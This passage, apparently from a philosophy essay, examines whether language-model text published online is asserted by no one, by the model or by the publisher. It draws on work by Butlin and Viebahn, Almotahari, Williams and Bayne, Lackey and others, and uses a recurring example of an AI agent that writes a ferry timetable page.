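The ferry sentence falls between the number and the veterans' accounts. It is about a public fact that readers could check, but they came to the website to avoid having to. Until they check, they need a reason to think the page is right, and the agent can give them one by sending them the timetable. It can therefore meet TsviBT's demands for sources and for answers. An agent that published under a fixed name could also build a record that readers could follow. Another commenter objected that everything TsviBT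 wrote about generated text is also true of text that people post anonymously. TsviBT replied that a reader could at least question the anonymous person, who might answer, but a reader could also question the agent, and it might answer too.

One commenter argued that even if models have minds, generated text is not the testimony of the person who posts it. Another compared the practice to hiring a ghostwriter to expand a rough draft, which raises the same worry but used to be too expensive to be common. This objection applies to anyone who passes off a model's words as their own, however capable the model is. But it no longer supports the view that no one is speaking, because the complaint is now that readers have been misled about who is speaking. The ferry agent could avoid this objection by signing its page.

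In the essay, TsviBT also advises people not to post generated text that contains something surprising they haven't checked. If they have checked it, TsviBT argues, they could write something better themselves, and if nothing in it is surprising, there is little reason to post it. A commenter disputed the claim that they could write something better, arguing that writing readable prose is a separate skill that some people who know a subject well lack. TsviBT accepts that the objection to a generated text weakens as a person changes more of it.

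### Something to lose

A signed page and a public record do not by themselves give an agent something to lose, because it may not matter to the agent whether anyone trusts it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, make having something to lose a condition of being able to assert. First, an entity's outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that their job is to be true or informative. Second, those who deal with the entity must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by rules.

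A language model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement, because the function of its outputs is just to be probable. If a common myth is the most likely continuation, a model that repeats it is working properly. Butlin and Viebahn accept that further training, for instance to give correct answers or to stay close to sources, may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but they argue that the model still cannot be an asserter because nobody can sanction it.

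As Williams and Bayne explain, sanctioning in this sense has three conditions:

1. The people who deal with the asserter keep track of its credibility.
2. The asserter is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the asserter.

People can easily keep track of how often a chatbot is right. Some chatbots may also meet the second condition, since developers adjust them in response to human ratings, which partly reflect how credible their answers seem. Butlin and Viebahn think that current chatbots fail the third. They compare chatbots to a thermometer that has a button for reporting bad readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough reports. Its users track its accuracy and it responds to their reports, but it would be odd to say that they have punished it or that it was asserting anything about the temperature. The thermometer lacks interests. In their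 view, having interests would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something in itself or its surroundings.

The ferry agent satisfies the first requirement, because its job is to report the timetable. Its beliefs and helpful emails have no bearing on whether it satisfies the second, because it could know everything about ferries and not care at all whether its readers trust it. The example therefore does not refute the argument.

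An agent with goals is a harder case. Suppose it spends weeks trying to attract more visitors to the island and needs readers' trust to do it. If they stop trusting it, it is less likely to succeed. That would count as a sanction if the agent cares about the goal, but not if it merely works towards the goal as the thermometer works towards accurate readings. Butlin and Viebahn give no full account of what having interests involves, so their argument leaves this case undecided.

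The thermometer example may also be weaker than it looks, because Williams and Bayne point out that a thermometer lacks more than interests. It cannot defend or explain a reading, or switch between reporting and joking. They suspect that if it had such abilities, people would be less sure that it was not even on the way to asserting. They also note that toddlers seem at least partly able to assert, even though losing credibility is not bad for them in any robust sense. They conclude that chatbots, too, are partial asserters.

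A model is harder to sanction for a published text than for a reply in a chat. Readers of an unsigned page do not know which model wrote it, so they cannot track that model's credibility. If the page is wrong, they will probably stop trusting the website rather than the model. Even a model that cared about its reputation would have little to fear from them.

### Respect for the hearer

Mahrad Almotahari, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues from Grice's own idea of cooperation. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, lays out the argument in six steps, which run roughly as follows:

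1. Speaking cooperatively requires discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they cannot speak cooperatively.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do when an assertion fully succeeds.
5. That ability requires being able to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models cannot make assertions.

Discursive respect is the disposition to give the other person's purpose in the conversation its proper weight when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. Almotahari borrows the general notion, which is distinct from admiration, from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who observes that a boxer can respect an opponent's left hook simply by taking it into account. In Grice's French example, B shows discursive respect by not making up a town, because B bears in mind that A is planning a trip. Almotahari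 accepts the first premise because following Grice's maxims means getting things right for the hearer in this way.

The fourth and fifth premises describe a successful assertion, in which the speaker tries to get things right for the hearer and the hearer learns something by taking the speaker's word. If the hearer discovers that the speaker didn't care what the hearer needed to know, this ordinary reason for belief disappears. The hearer may still have other evidence that the speaker's sentences are reliable, but relying on that evidence is more like reading a clock than taking someone's word.

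Almotahari reserves the word "assertion" for the cooperative way of passing on knowledge, and admits that this is partly a choice of terminology. Very young children do not make assertions in this technical sense because they cannot yet cooperate as Grice describes, though people would ordinarily say that they do. The conclusion is therefore narrower than it sounds, since it allows that people can learn from models, perhaps as animals learn from one another's signals.

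The second premise needs the most defence, and Almotahari supports it by considering what people owe models rather than how models work. When two people pursue something together and one takes the other's aims into account, the other benefits and ought to do the same in return. Someone who doesn't is free riding. So someone who asks a lost stranger at a station whether he needs help can't interrupt his answer to say she was only curious, and then leave. A person who walks away while a friend is in mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation. But a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still responding owes it nothing. If the chatbot had shown the user discursive respect, or anything that plays the same role, the user would have owed it some respect in return, so Almotahari concludes that it had shown none.

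Almotahari's tentative explanation is that being disregarded in conversation can make people feel small, and if the feeling is bad enough, it harms them. Current models are not vulnerable in this way.

Almotahari's argument allows that models may already know a great deal about the world, so more knowledge would not make a model capable of assertion. The ferry agent believes what it writes and answers its email, but a reader who deletes its reply half-read does not wrong it. By Almotahari's reasoning, it is therefore still incapable of assertion. Almotahari accepts that the same reasoning would count in favour of a model that could suffer from disrespect.

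The difficulty is the step from what people owe a speaker to what the speaker can do. Almotahari's definition of discursive respect mentions weighing the hearer's purposes and acting on them, but not vulnerability to harm. An angel whom nothing could hurt or offend might still consider each questioner's purposes carefully before telling the truth. If people owe the angel no courtesy because they cannot harm it, Almotahari's reasoning implies that it never asserts anything, which is hard to accept. If they do owe it courtesy, the obligation does not come from its vulnerability, and a model's lack of vulnerability doesn't explain why people owe it nothing.

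Almotahari also allows exceptions to the rule that respect requires respect in return. An adult talking with a small child considers the child's purposes without expecting the same in return, because the success of the conversation depends mostly on the adult. When someone consults an expert agent, success may depend mostly on the agent, so the user might owe it no respect in return even if it did have discursive respect. Almotahari could answer that adult users, unlike small children, can return the respect.

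A second argument based on Grice's work concerns what models understand. On Grice's early account of meaning, a speaker must intend the hearer to form a belief. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that nobody can intend this without the concept of a belief, and that having this concept means understanding what beliefs cause people to do. Tiehen then relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who holds that no system can learn about causes purely from statistical patterns. For example, church records from Murcia in Spain show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had held prayers for rain in the previous month. This pattern alone cannot establish whether prayer brings rain or whether people pray during droughts, which tend to end in rain.

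Tiehen argues that if Pearl is right, models trained on patterns in text do not understand causes, and therefore do not understand beliefs and cannot assert. Tiehen acknowledges that other researchers dispute Pearl's claim, and that models do fairly well on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Agents are a further problem for the argument, because Pearl's limit applies to systems that learn only from observation. An agent that changes a line of code and runs the program again is intervening, much as an experimenter does. To the extent that developers train agents on the results of such actions, Tiehen's argument is weaker against them than Almotahari's is.

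### Answering for a claim

Another argument for the view uses Robert Brandom's theory, on which anyone who asserts a claim must defend it and hearers may rely on it. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) start from the belief, widespread in the ethics of AI, that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. For Brandom, making a claim is an action, and people are responsible for their claims as they are for their other actions. Sparrow and Flenady argue that if machines cannot be responsible for any of their actions, they cannot be responsible for claims either, and so cannot assert or testify.

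Brandom illustrates the theory with a parrot whose trainer has taught it to squawk "That is red" at red things. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as they could from a light sensor. A person who says "That is red" also commits to the thing's being coloured and not green, and the listener can use the claim itself as a premise in further reasoning. The commitments extend to behaviour. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run, has not grasped what the words mean. Sparrow and Flenady classify AI outputs with the parrot's squawks.

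They anticipate the reply that models can trace such connections. They accept that ChatGPT could sometimes report that a red thing is coloured and cannot also be green, but object that it could not stop at a red light, or be responsible for failing to. Agents have weakened the objection about action, because they can act on their own claims. After writing that the last ferry leaves at eight, for example, the ferry agent could book a reader on the seven o'clock crossing. The objection about responsibility still stands if machines cannot be responsible for anything.

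Sparrow and Flenady think machines cannot be morally responsible because responsibility makes sense only for something that could feel remorse and that others could punish. In their view, people can tell real remorse from pretence only by reading a face, a voice and a body. Sparrow and Flenady know this explanation is controversial, but their argument requires only that machines are not morally responsible, whatever the reason.

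Whether the ferry agent can assert then depends on what it takes to answer for a claim. An asserter may only need to give reasons when challenged, and withdraw the claim if the reasons turn out to be bad. The ferry agent can do this by sending a doubtful reader the timetable and correcting the page if it was wrong. Williams and Bayne observe that advanced chatbots already defend, explain and retract their statements to an impressive degree. But an asserter may also need to be open to blame. Sparrow and Flenady clearly have this in mind, since they mention the shame of missing an obvious detail, exclusion from later discussions and formal punishment for professional malpractice. On this stricter reading, the agent cannot assert, despite its beliefs and good answers.

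They call the resulting problem the testimony gap. They say that if a machine cannot testify, its outputs are worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for them. That is too strong, and it fits badly with what they accept about the parrot. Someone who has watched the ferry agent get the timetable right for a year has good evidence that its next statement about the ferries is true, even if nobody vouches for it. But if the statement is false, the reader has no one to blame.

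Sparrow and Flenady think that people seldom notice the gap because someone, such as a designer or a regulator, has usually vouched for a machine before the public relies on it. They also see a danger that, under this arrangement, people may be held responsible for claims they never made and had no way of checking. If the machine turns out to be wrong, "the machine said so" may excuse a person who vouched for it, but it does not justify the claim.

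According to Columbia Journalism Review, a German court recently held Google liable for false information in AI Overview, the generated summaries in its search results. The court did so even though it described the text as the result of an algorithm and "not the expression of an acquired conviction of the persons expressing it".

Several philosophers have tried to close the gap by treating a model's statements as proxy assertions that its owner makes through it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises the difficulty that the commitments people take on in speech hold between a particular speaker and a particular hearer. A reader who emails the ferry agent to ask how it knows when the last ferry leaves is asking the party that made the statement. The website's owner could compensate the reader for a missed crossing, but may never have had any view about the departure time.

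## The view that the language model itself asserts

The opposing view is that a language model is a speaker, or close to one. The case for it can start with a much simpler machine. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, compare two airport gate announcements, one made by an employee and the other by a computer, in the same words over the same loudspeaker. They have the same function, passengers learn the gate from them in the same way, and hearing one is just like hearing the other. If the employee has asserted something, Freiman and Miller see no good reason to deny that the computer has.

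An obvious difference is that the employee could lie. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine goes straight from its internal state to its printout, so a false printout is a breakdown and never a lie. He thought asserting involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes. Freiman and Miller reply that the employee's ability to lie is no reason to treat the two announcements differently. They also mention machines designed to give false information. An engineer told them that the automatic message "your call is third in line" may give whatever number the designers think will keep callers waiting, and carmakers set speedometers to show more than the true speed. These machines mislead people, but the designers seem to be the insincere ones.

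Even the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who calls automated announcements "fake testimony", accepts that passengers have no less reason to believe an announcement once they discover that a computer is speaking. Freiman and Miller prefer the term quasi-testimony. A machine's words qualify if people designed the machine to produce them in a way that sounds enough like testimony to the hearer, and under standards similar to those for human testimony in the same setting. In 2020 they listed four remaining differences between machines and people: machines were not playful or imaginative, they kept to scripts in a single context, they made different kinds of error, and they lacked moral worth. Language models have since largely removed the first two differences.

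The loudspeaker comparison may show less than it seems to, because the employee is an unusual speaker who reads out a gate number that someone else chose. Freiman and Miller describe a similar case for a different purpose. A constable on patrol wants to know how his wife is, so he asks a paperboy, who asks a woman hanging out laundry, who shouts to a neighbour, who shouts to the wife. Her answer, "I'm fine," returns along the same chain. She is responsible for its truth, and the others are responsible only for passing it on accurately. If the airport employee is like the paperboy, the example shows only that a computer can replace a messenger.

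When a language model writes "The last ferry leaves at eight", it is not relaying a sentence that someone gave it. Williams and Bayne, crediting Freiman, say that this separates chatbots from recorded messages such as "Please mind the gap". The model is in one way more of a speaker than an airport loudspeaker, since it determines what its sentence says. But passengers can rely on the loudspeaker because someone at the airport knows the gate, and there may be nobody behind the model's sentence who knows when the last ferry leaves.

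### Reasons for and against

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take chatbot assertion seriously. First, being informative is arguably part of a chatbot's function, as Butlin and Viebahn accept for some models. Second, being informative helps explain why people keep using chatbots. Third, chatbots defend, explain and retract what they have said.

The remaining reason is that chatbots seem to do different things with words, such as asking questions, giving warnings, quoting people and playing games. Researchers worry when a model "hallucinates", or presents a falsehood as fact, but not when it invents a ferry for a short story a user requested. The complaint about hallucination makes sense only if the model presents some of its outputs as fact and not others. That distinction looks very much like the one between asserting and telling a story.

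On the other side are four objections:

1. Chatbots may not understand the words they produce.
2. They may lack beliefs and intentions. Liars don't believe what they assert, but they can at least believe or disbelieve it.
3. They may be unable to reason about what a hearer thinks, as Grice's account of meaning requires.
4. They may not be subject to the rules of assertion, for example because nobody can sanction them.

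Williams and Bayne see a dilemma. Those who deny that chatbots assert should explain why they seem to, which earlier critics have not done, while those who think chatbots do assert must answer the objections. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suggest that existing theories of assertion are too closely modelled on human beings, and that a more abstract theory would include machines. Williams and Bayne are doubtful, because someone would have to work out such a theory and show that it is better than the existing ones. They also reject two compromises, one on which a chatbot speaks for its owner and another on which it is a character in a game of make-believe.

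### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne draw their own answer from child development. An infant who manages a few hesitant steps is no longer just a crawler but can't quite walk either, and speech develops in a similar way. A toddler who is asked what she did today might answer "zoo!" She seems to be doing something like what her older brother does when he says that he went to the zoo, yet she may not fully meet any of the usual conditions for assertion. Williams and Bayne call her a proto-asserter, meaning that she has only some of the features of an asserter, or has them only to a limited degree. They classify chatbots as proto-asserters too, though chatbots differ from toddlers in which features they have and to what degree.

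| What assertion may require | Toddler | Chatbot, as Williams and Bayne judged it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the words | Partial and sometimes confused | Partial, but perhaps firmer than a young child's for many concepts |
| Beliefs and intentions | Uncertain | Probably some states that resemble beliefs, and possibly some that resemble intentions |
| Reasoning about what the hearer thinks | Limited, though researchers disagree about how limited | Unreliable, though perhaps with some sensitivity to what the hearer needs |
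| Grasp of the rules | Rudimentary | Behaviour largely fits the rules |
| Being open to sanction | Learns from correction, but losing credibility does the child no real harm | Some respond to correction, but losing credibility does them no real harm |

Williams and Bayne argue that a system can partly understand a concept by being sensitive to its role in reasoning. Blind people can know a lot about red without having seen it, and nobody learns what infinity is by seeing it. In any case, leading models can now process images and sound as well as text.

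Eric Todd and colleagues found compact internal states in language models that correspond to tasks, such as translating a text into Spanish or giving the opposite of a word. They could start or interrupt a task across a wide range of texts by manipulating these states. Williams and Bayne suggest that the states may play part of the role of an intention, since they guide what the model does. But guiding a translation is still far from intending a reader to form a belief by recognising that very intention.

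Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object to a middle category. In their view, promising, asserting and betting are not matters of degree, and it is unclear what it would mean for something to be partly a speech act. Williams and Bayne reply that the abilities behind assertion appear piecemeal, so the capacity to assert probably develops gradually rather than arriving at a single milestone. The two positions are compatible if one concerns acts and the other concerns abilities, since a speaker could gradually become able to assert even if each utterance either is or isn't an assertion.

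Readers of a published page need to know whether they can trust what that particular page says. The toddler's parent works out what "zoo!" means from background knowledge and, if it mattered, might ask whoever took her out. In Grice's French example, A relies on much more, because A interprets B's vague answer by assuming that B would have named the town if B had known it. With a proto-asserter, that assumption is only as reliable as the speaker's tendency to leave out what it doesn't know, and classifying the speaker as a proto-asserter does not establish how strong that tendency is.

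Proto-assertion is a more informative category than quasi-testimony, which also covers loudspeaker announcements and the date stamps on photographs. A date stamp has too few of the relevant features to count as a proto-assertion. Freiman and Miller seem to regard quasi-testimony as a kind of testimony, whereas proto-assertion falls short of assertion, as toddling falls short of walking.

### Several abilities under one word

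Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, takes a further step and argues that the question in the title has no single answer, because "speaking" covers abilities that can come apart. Suppose a model writes that the capital of France is Paris. Leighton asks four things about it:

- **Does the sentence have a role in reasoning?** It does. Readers can infer that Paris is in France and rule out Lyon as the capital.
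- **Is the sentence about the world?** Theories of meaning disagree. For some, it is enough that people use the sentence within a practice in which they check such claims against the facts and withdraw the false ones. Others also require a speaker's intentions or a suitable causal connection with Paris.
- **Does the model adjust to the rules of conversation?** It does. If a user asks what Paris is known for and then explains that they meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and describes the Texan city.
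- **Does the model recognise its claims as commitments of its own?** Leighton thinks that current models lack this ability entirely.

Leighton also rejects the idea that using language requires the intentions Grice described. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie has no such intentions, and people who ask "How's it going?" are often just being friendly. These are good counterexamples to a claim about language in general, but they are less relevant to assertion, because neither speaker is putting a claim forward as true. Leighton's example closest to assertion is a note reading "It's raining" that someone scribbled absent-mindedly. A passer-by can use it as information about the weather, but that doesn't make it an assertion.

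The last of the four abilities matters most for the maxim of quality, because hearers have little reason to presume that a speaker who disowns every claim is following the maxim. As evidence that models lack this ability, Leighton notes that a model may accept a correction and then repeat the mistake in a new conversation. It may also argue for an action in one conversation and against it in another, with no pressure to reconcile the two. Giving the model a memory would not be enough, since retrieving an earlier statement is different from treating it as binding. Leighton calls a model's outputs "commitment-apt", meaning that they can serve as claims in a discussion, although the commitments belong to the people who develop, deploy and use the model.

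Some of this evidence concerns behaviour that developers can change. The ferry agent from the previous section could keep a log of everything it has published, detect when a new page contradicts an old one, correct whichever is wrong and tell the readers who had asked. If Leighton replied that the agent still isn't conscious of the claims as its own, then no behaviour could show that a model had taken on a commitment, and the examples of forgetful chatbots would no longer support the argument. Leighton is also not entirely consistent about how permanent the gap is, describing it as a conceptual distinction that better training will not overcome but limiting the analysis to current systems.

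In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili compares theories of assertion and reaches a similarly divided result. Machine utterances meet the criteria of some theories better than others, which would explain why people feel both that models assert and that they don't. Whether a model asserts depends on its internal states if asserting is expressing a belief, but on who can answer for the claim if asserting is taking on a commitment.

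### How a developer draws the line

Developers have to decide which of a model's outputs honesty rules should cover. Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which it also uses in training. The document says that Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true". This standard is stricter than many people's, since it rules out even the white lie of claiming to love an unwanted gift.

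It applies only to sincere assertions, which Askell and Carlsmith define as genuine first-person assertions that a claim is true. They contrast these with performative assertions, which "both speakers" understand are not direct statements of what the asserter thinks. If a user asks Claude for a persuasive essay, a list of counterarguments or a character's lines, Claude can write things it doesn't believe without lying, though it might add a caveat. Context can also make this clear without an explicit request. Claude can explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot, because the user understands the framework and can ask separately whether tarot predicts anything.

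Askell and Carlsmith therefore use harm avoidance, not honesty rules, to decide whether Claude should write a misleading article for someone. They don't want Claude to produce deceptive or harmful essays, and they ask it to weigh the possible harms and benefits of borderline requests.

The document describes what Anthropic wants. It is not evidence that Claude has beliefs or first-person views to express, which would have to be tested by experiment. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as they describe. But the distinction is useful even to people who doubt that Claude has beliefs, because it shows that a model capable of sincere assertion would still produce a lot of text without asserting it.

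### An article written on request

Suppose the owner of a website about an island asks Claude for an article persuading visitors to come by ferry instead of flying. Claude writes that the ferry is the most pleasant way to arrive. In a covering note, it tells the owner that it took the sailing times from the ferry company's timetable. The owner publishes the article without opening it. Suppose also that Claude understands every word, has beliefs and can assert things.

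Claude sincerely asserts the covering note to the owner, but not the sentence about the most pleasant way to arrive, because both know that Claude was asked to make a case. The owner hasn't sincerely asserted that sentence either, since she has never seen it and so has no belief about what it says. She may believe that Claude's articles are generally good. In an objection that Freiman and Miller discuss, a thermometer's maker similarly vouches for the instrument but not for a particular reading. Yet the sentence looks to readers like any other claim.

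This result doesn't depend on any of the four objections to chatbot assertion. Even if Williams and Bayne's proto-asserters became full asserters, commissioned articles that nobody read would still lack a believing speaker.

Publishing the article doesn't stop it from being performative or turn it into Claude's first-person testimony, even though readers don't know about the request. Askell and Carlsmith's definition mentions only what "both speakers" know, and a reader is neither of them. If a radio station broadcast an actor's line from a play as though it were an interview, it would mislead listeners, but the actor would not have asserted anything. The station would have removed the context that showed the actor was performing, as the owner does when she publishes the article without the request.

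A request for a plain factual guide is harder to classify. The owner wants the truth about the ferries, and nobody is playing a part or arguing for an assigned side. When Claude gives her the guide, it is probably asserting the departure times to her, much as a researcher drafting a briefing asserts its contents to the minister. If Claude believes them, the guide has a believing speaker, but that speaker was addressing the owner, which makes the guide's readers a little like eavesdroppers. Freiman and Miller mention that on Jennifer Lackey's account of testimony, people can learn from a speaker who never intended to inform them. But an eavesdropper usually hears enough of the conversation to tell whether the speaker is serious, while a reader who sees only the finished page can't tell whether the owner asked for a guide or an advertisement.

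Human writing can also contain claims that no one sincerely asserts. A copywriter may praise a ferry she has never taken, for a client who never reads the copy. A ferry owner can use a model to produce hundreds of such pages in an afternoon at very little cost.

The view that the model asserts is therefore most plausible for a chatbot that answers a reader's own question, because the model is addressing the person who will rely on the answer. It is nearly as plausible for the ferry agent if the agent was told to keep an accurate guide, since the agent selects the claims, publishes them and replies to readers' emails. It is least plausible for persuasive copy that someone else commissions and posts.

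Even in the best cases, treating the model as the speaker raises a problem about responsibility. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that either machines don't really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility. Suppose a model tells a reader that the last ferry leaves at nine, but it leaves at eight and the reader misses it. If the model is the speaker, the speaker may be able to offer only an apology and a corrected page.

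## The view that the publisher is the speaker

Suppose a language model writes a web page that gives the wrong departure time for the last ferry, and a reader misses it. Whoever runs the website chose to publish the page and, unlike the model, can pay for the reader's taxi. Perhaps the publisher is therefore the one who asserts the departure time, and it matters no more that a model chose the words than it would if a freelancer had.

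### Speaking through someone else

When Donald Trump accused Barack Obama in March 2017 of tapping his phones, Obama denied it through his spokesperson, Kevin Lewis. Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, uses this as an example of an assertion that a principal makes through a proxy, who speaks on the principal's behalf. Obama made the denial, although Lewis produced the words. If Obama had ordered the surveillance, he would have been lying, even if Lewis believed the statement. Organisations also depend on proxies. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, notes that a corporation files for bankruptcy when its lawyers submit the papers.

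A spokesperson delivers a message for a politician, whereas a speechwriter writes words for the politician to deliver. A politician who reads out a speech makes the claims in it, even though the speechwriter wrote them. A publisher who uses a model resembles that politician, since the model drafts the text and the publisher makes it public.

The comparison with a speechwriter also works if models have no intentions. According to *Proxy Responsibility*, a proxy acts intentionally for the principal, and a model may not have intentions. But a politician who delivered a speech taken from a model, or from a book of sample speeches, would still be making its claims.

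The philosopher Philip Nickel applied the idea of a proxy to machines in 2013. In his example, which Williams and Bayne retell, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She makes the request, but he is responsible for it. Nickel concluded that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody.

The best argument for treating the publisher as the speaker is that a publisher has credibility to protect, which models seem to lack. Butlin and Viebahn deny that chatbots can assert, because losing credibility is not bad for them. It is bad for newspaper publishers, who know that their readers remember mistakes. Butlin and Viebahn also accept that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions. A publisher benefits when readers take its pages as information, so it could hardly dismiss a wrong page as mere output.

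Commitment theories of assertion support this argument, because someone can take on a commitment without having the matching belief. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, compares accounts based on liability, like Peirce's, with accounts based on giving reasons, like Brandom's, and finds the second kind easier to defend. A publisher can easily take on liability, since it may face complaints over a page nobody at the company has opened. Giving reasons takes more work, but a publisher can do it by looking up the timetable when a reader asks.

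### Authority, awareness and answerability

Proxy assertion works most clearly when the principal has given authority for the statement, is aware of its content and can answer for it.

Authority means that the principal has allowed the proxy to speak for it on the subject. If a hacker posts a false timetable on a ferry company's website, the company has not asserted that the times are right. A press officer who may announce sailing times cannot announce a merger on her own initiative. A publisher authorizes a model's text by deciding to publish it, or by setting up a program to publish whatever the model writes.

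Awareness means knowing which claims the statement makes. Answerability means that the audience can challenge the principal, who can then defend the claim or withdraw it.

| Text | Authority | Awareness | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page that an editor checked against the timetable | The editor chose to publish it | The editor knows each claim | The editor can cite the timetable |
| Page that an editor skimmed | The editor chose to publish it | The editor knows roughly what is in it | The editor can answer after looking into the claim |
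| Page that a named company published unread | The company gave it in advance | Nobody at the company knows the claims | The company can investigate and correct, but had no reasons of its own for the claim |
| Page published unread on an anonymous site | An unknown owner gave it in advance | Nobody knows the claims | Readers have nobody to ask |
| False page that a hacker posted | The company gave none | The company learns of it later | The company can remove it, but has no claim to defend |

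The checked page is an easy case, because its editor asserts the departure time, believes it and has evidence for it. The page that a named company published unread is harder, because the company gave the page its authority and can respond to complaints, but did not know what it said.

Jennifer Lackey's work on groups gives some reason to think that a company can assert something its members are unaware of. She argues in *Group Assertion* that a group can assert a claim even when no individual does. *On Testimony*, her interview with 3:16 AM, includes the case of a group whose members each enter data into a system. The system combines the data, and a spokesperson conveys the result. The members could not testify to the result themselves because they do not know it.

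A company whose program combines ferry timetables and posts the answer looks much like Lackey's group. In her example, though, an authorized spokesperson presents the group's conclusion to the public, and automatic publishing removes that person. Lackey also holds that a group believes something only if at least some of the relevant members do. So even if the company is the speaker and has asserted the departure time, it doesn't believe what it asserted.

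There is also no agreed account of group assertion that could settle the matter. The standard account recognises two kinds, one in which members coordinate and one in which a spokesperson speaks for them. Garibay Garcia rejects this account in *Authority and group assertion*.

### A teacher who does not believe her lesson

Lackey's best-known example suggests that a speaker may not need to believe a claim to assert it responsibly. Stella, a creationist teacher, teaches evolution on good evidence without believing it, and her pupils would be worse off if she taught them her own beliefs instead. Lackey's standard requires a speaker to make a claim at least partly because the claim is reasonable to believe.

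An editor can be in Stella's position. Suppose he has lived on the island for years and can't stop believing that the last ferry leaves at nine. The current timetable says eight, and he recognises that it is better evidence than his memory, so he approves a page that says eight. Readers could hardly ask more of him, but he doesn't believe what he has published.

People who think that proper assertion requires belief or knowledge have several replies to Lackey. One is that Stella does believe in evolution in the sense that matters. She plans lessons around it and would mark an exam by it, and she may lack only a feeling of conviction. But anyone who gives this reply has to deny part of Lackey's description, and Stella may rely on the opposite view everywhere outside the classroom.

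Alternatively, they can accept that Stella breaks the rule of assertion but say that her duty to her pupils outweighs it, much as kindness might justify a white lie. This position is consistent, but it makes the rule difficult to test, because its defenders could explain away any counterexample by finding a weightier duty.

Another reply treats Stella as a kind of proxy. Her pupils know that she is teaching the school's biology course, and the biologists behind the course believe and know what she says. On this view, the example still has believing speakers, though Stella is not one of them. A generated page might have believers behind it too, if the model took the departure time from the ferry company. But the model may equally have made the time up, and a publisher who hasn't checked cannot tell which.

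Defenders of a knowledge rule can also ask what would happen if Stella admitted her disbelief. Matthew Benton's juror, who says that the defendant was innocent and then admits that he doesn't believe it, confuses his listener. Stella's pupils might be just as confused, which would suggest that her lesson had relied on their assuming she believed it. But Stella can give them a good answer, which is to ignore her opinion and look at the fossils. Hearers have less need for a speaker to believe a claim when the speaker can show them the evidence for it.

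Stella's example supports the view much more strongly for a publisher who checks the text than for one who doesn't. Stella understood the claim, had evidence for it and made it because of that evidence. The owner of an automatic website could have a different kind of evidence. If she had paid someone to check 200 of its pages and 196 were accurate, she could reasonably expect the next one to be accurate. But that evidence wouldn't be her reason for publishing the ferry sentence, because she doesn't know the sentence is there.

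### Finding the principal and the claim

Williams and Bayne reject the proxy account of chatbots partly because there is usually no clear principal for the chatbot to speak for. The child buying flour speaks for her father, but when a general-purpose chatbot answers a question, no particular person is making a claim through it.

Williams and Bayne discuss one case with a better candidate for the speaker. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel imagine a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines, and the department implicitly endorses whatever the system issues. Williams and Bayne reply that this covers only systems that someone uses to produce text on their own behalf, with a blanket endorsement of the results. That is a serious limitation for a theory of chatbots in general, but a much smaller one for a theory of publishing, because a website's owner uses the system in this way.

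Their second reason, taken from Butlin and Viebahn, is a dilemma about what kind of proxy a chatbot could be. Someone who reads out a script only transmits the principal's assertion, but a chatbot that composes its own sentences seems to do more. A spokesperson with more freedom also asserts things about what the principal believes. To be that kind of proxy, a chatbot would need understanding, beliefs and something to lose, so the original objections to chatbot assertion apply again.

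A publisher can avoid the dilemma by treating the model as a speechwriter. But politicians normally read a speech before giving it, and otherwise they learn what is in it as they speak. A publisher who posts a page unread may never learn what is in it, so it is unclear what the publisher has asserted, even when it is clear who the publisher is.

This is less of a problem for the police department. It may not know that its system fined a particular driver this morning, but it knows the offences and penalties, and every fine applies a rule it has adopted. The owner of a general website has adopted no rule from which the ferry's departure time follows. At most, she has endorsed everything on the site. If Tuesday's paper reports a fire in Leeds, someone who says "Everything in Tuesday's paper is true" is committed to there having been a fire, but has not told anyone about it. Similarly, the owner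 may be committed to the claim that the last ferry leaves at nine without having said so. If another page on the site lists eight o'clock, she is committed to both times.

The philosopher Guido Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that a company can have responsibilities for a chatbot without taking on all the commitments in its speech. He imagines an advanced version of Amazon's Alexa that keeps learning after a customer buys it. If the customer orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. But if Alexa wrongly says that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks the customer cannot reasonably blame Amazon, because the device it sold makes mistakes as it learns and no engineer controls its individual remarks.

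A publisher who chooses not to read a web page before publishing it has less of an excuse than Löhr's Amazon, since nobody could review each remark in a live conversation before the customer hears it. The publisher is therefore easier to blame for a false page, but it doesn't follow that the publisher asserted what was on it. A café owner who never looks at her noticeboard may be at fault for leaving a false notice up for weeks, but she hasn't told her customers that it is true.

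### Reading is not composing

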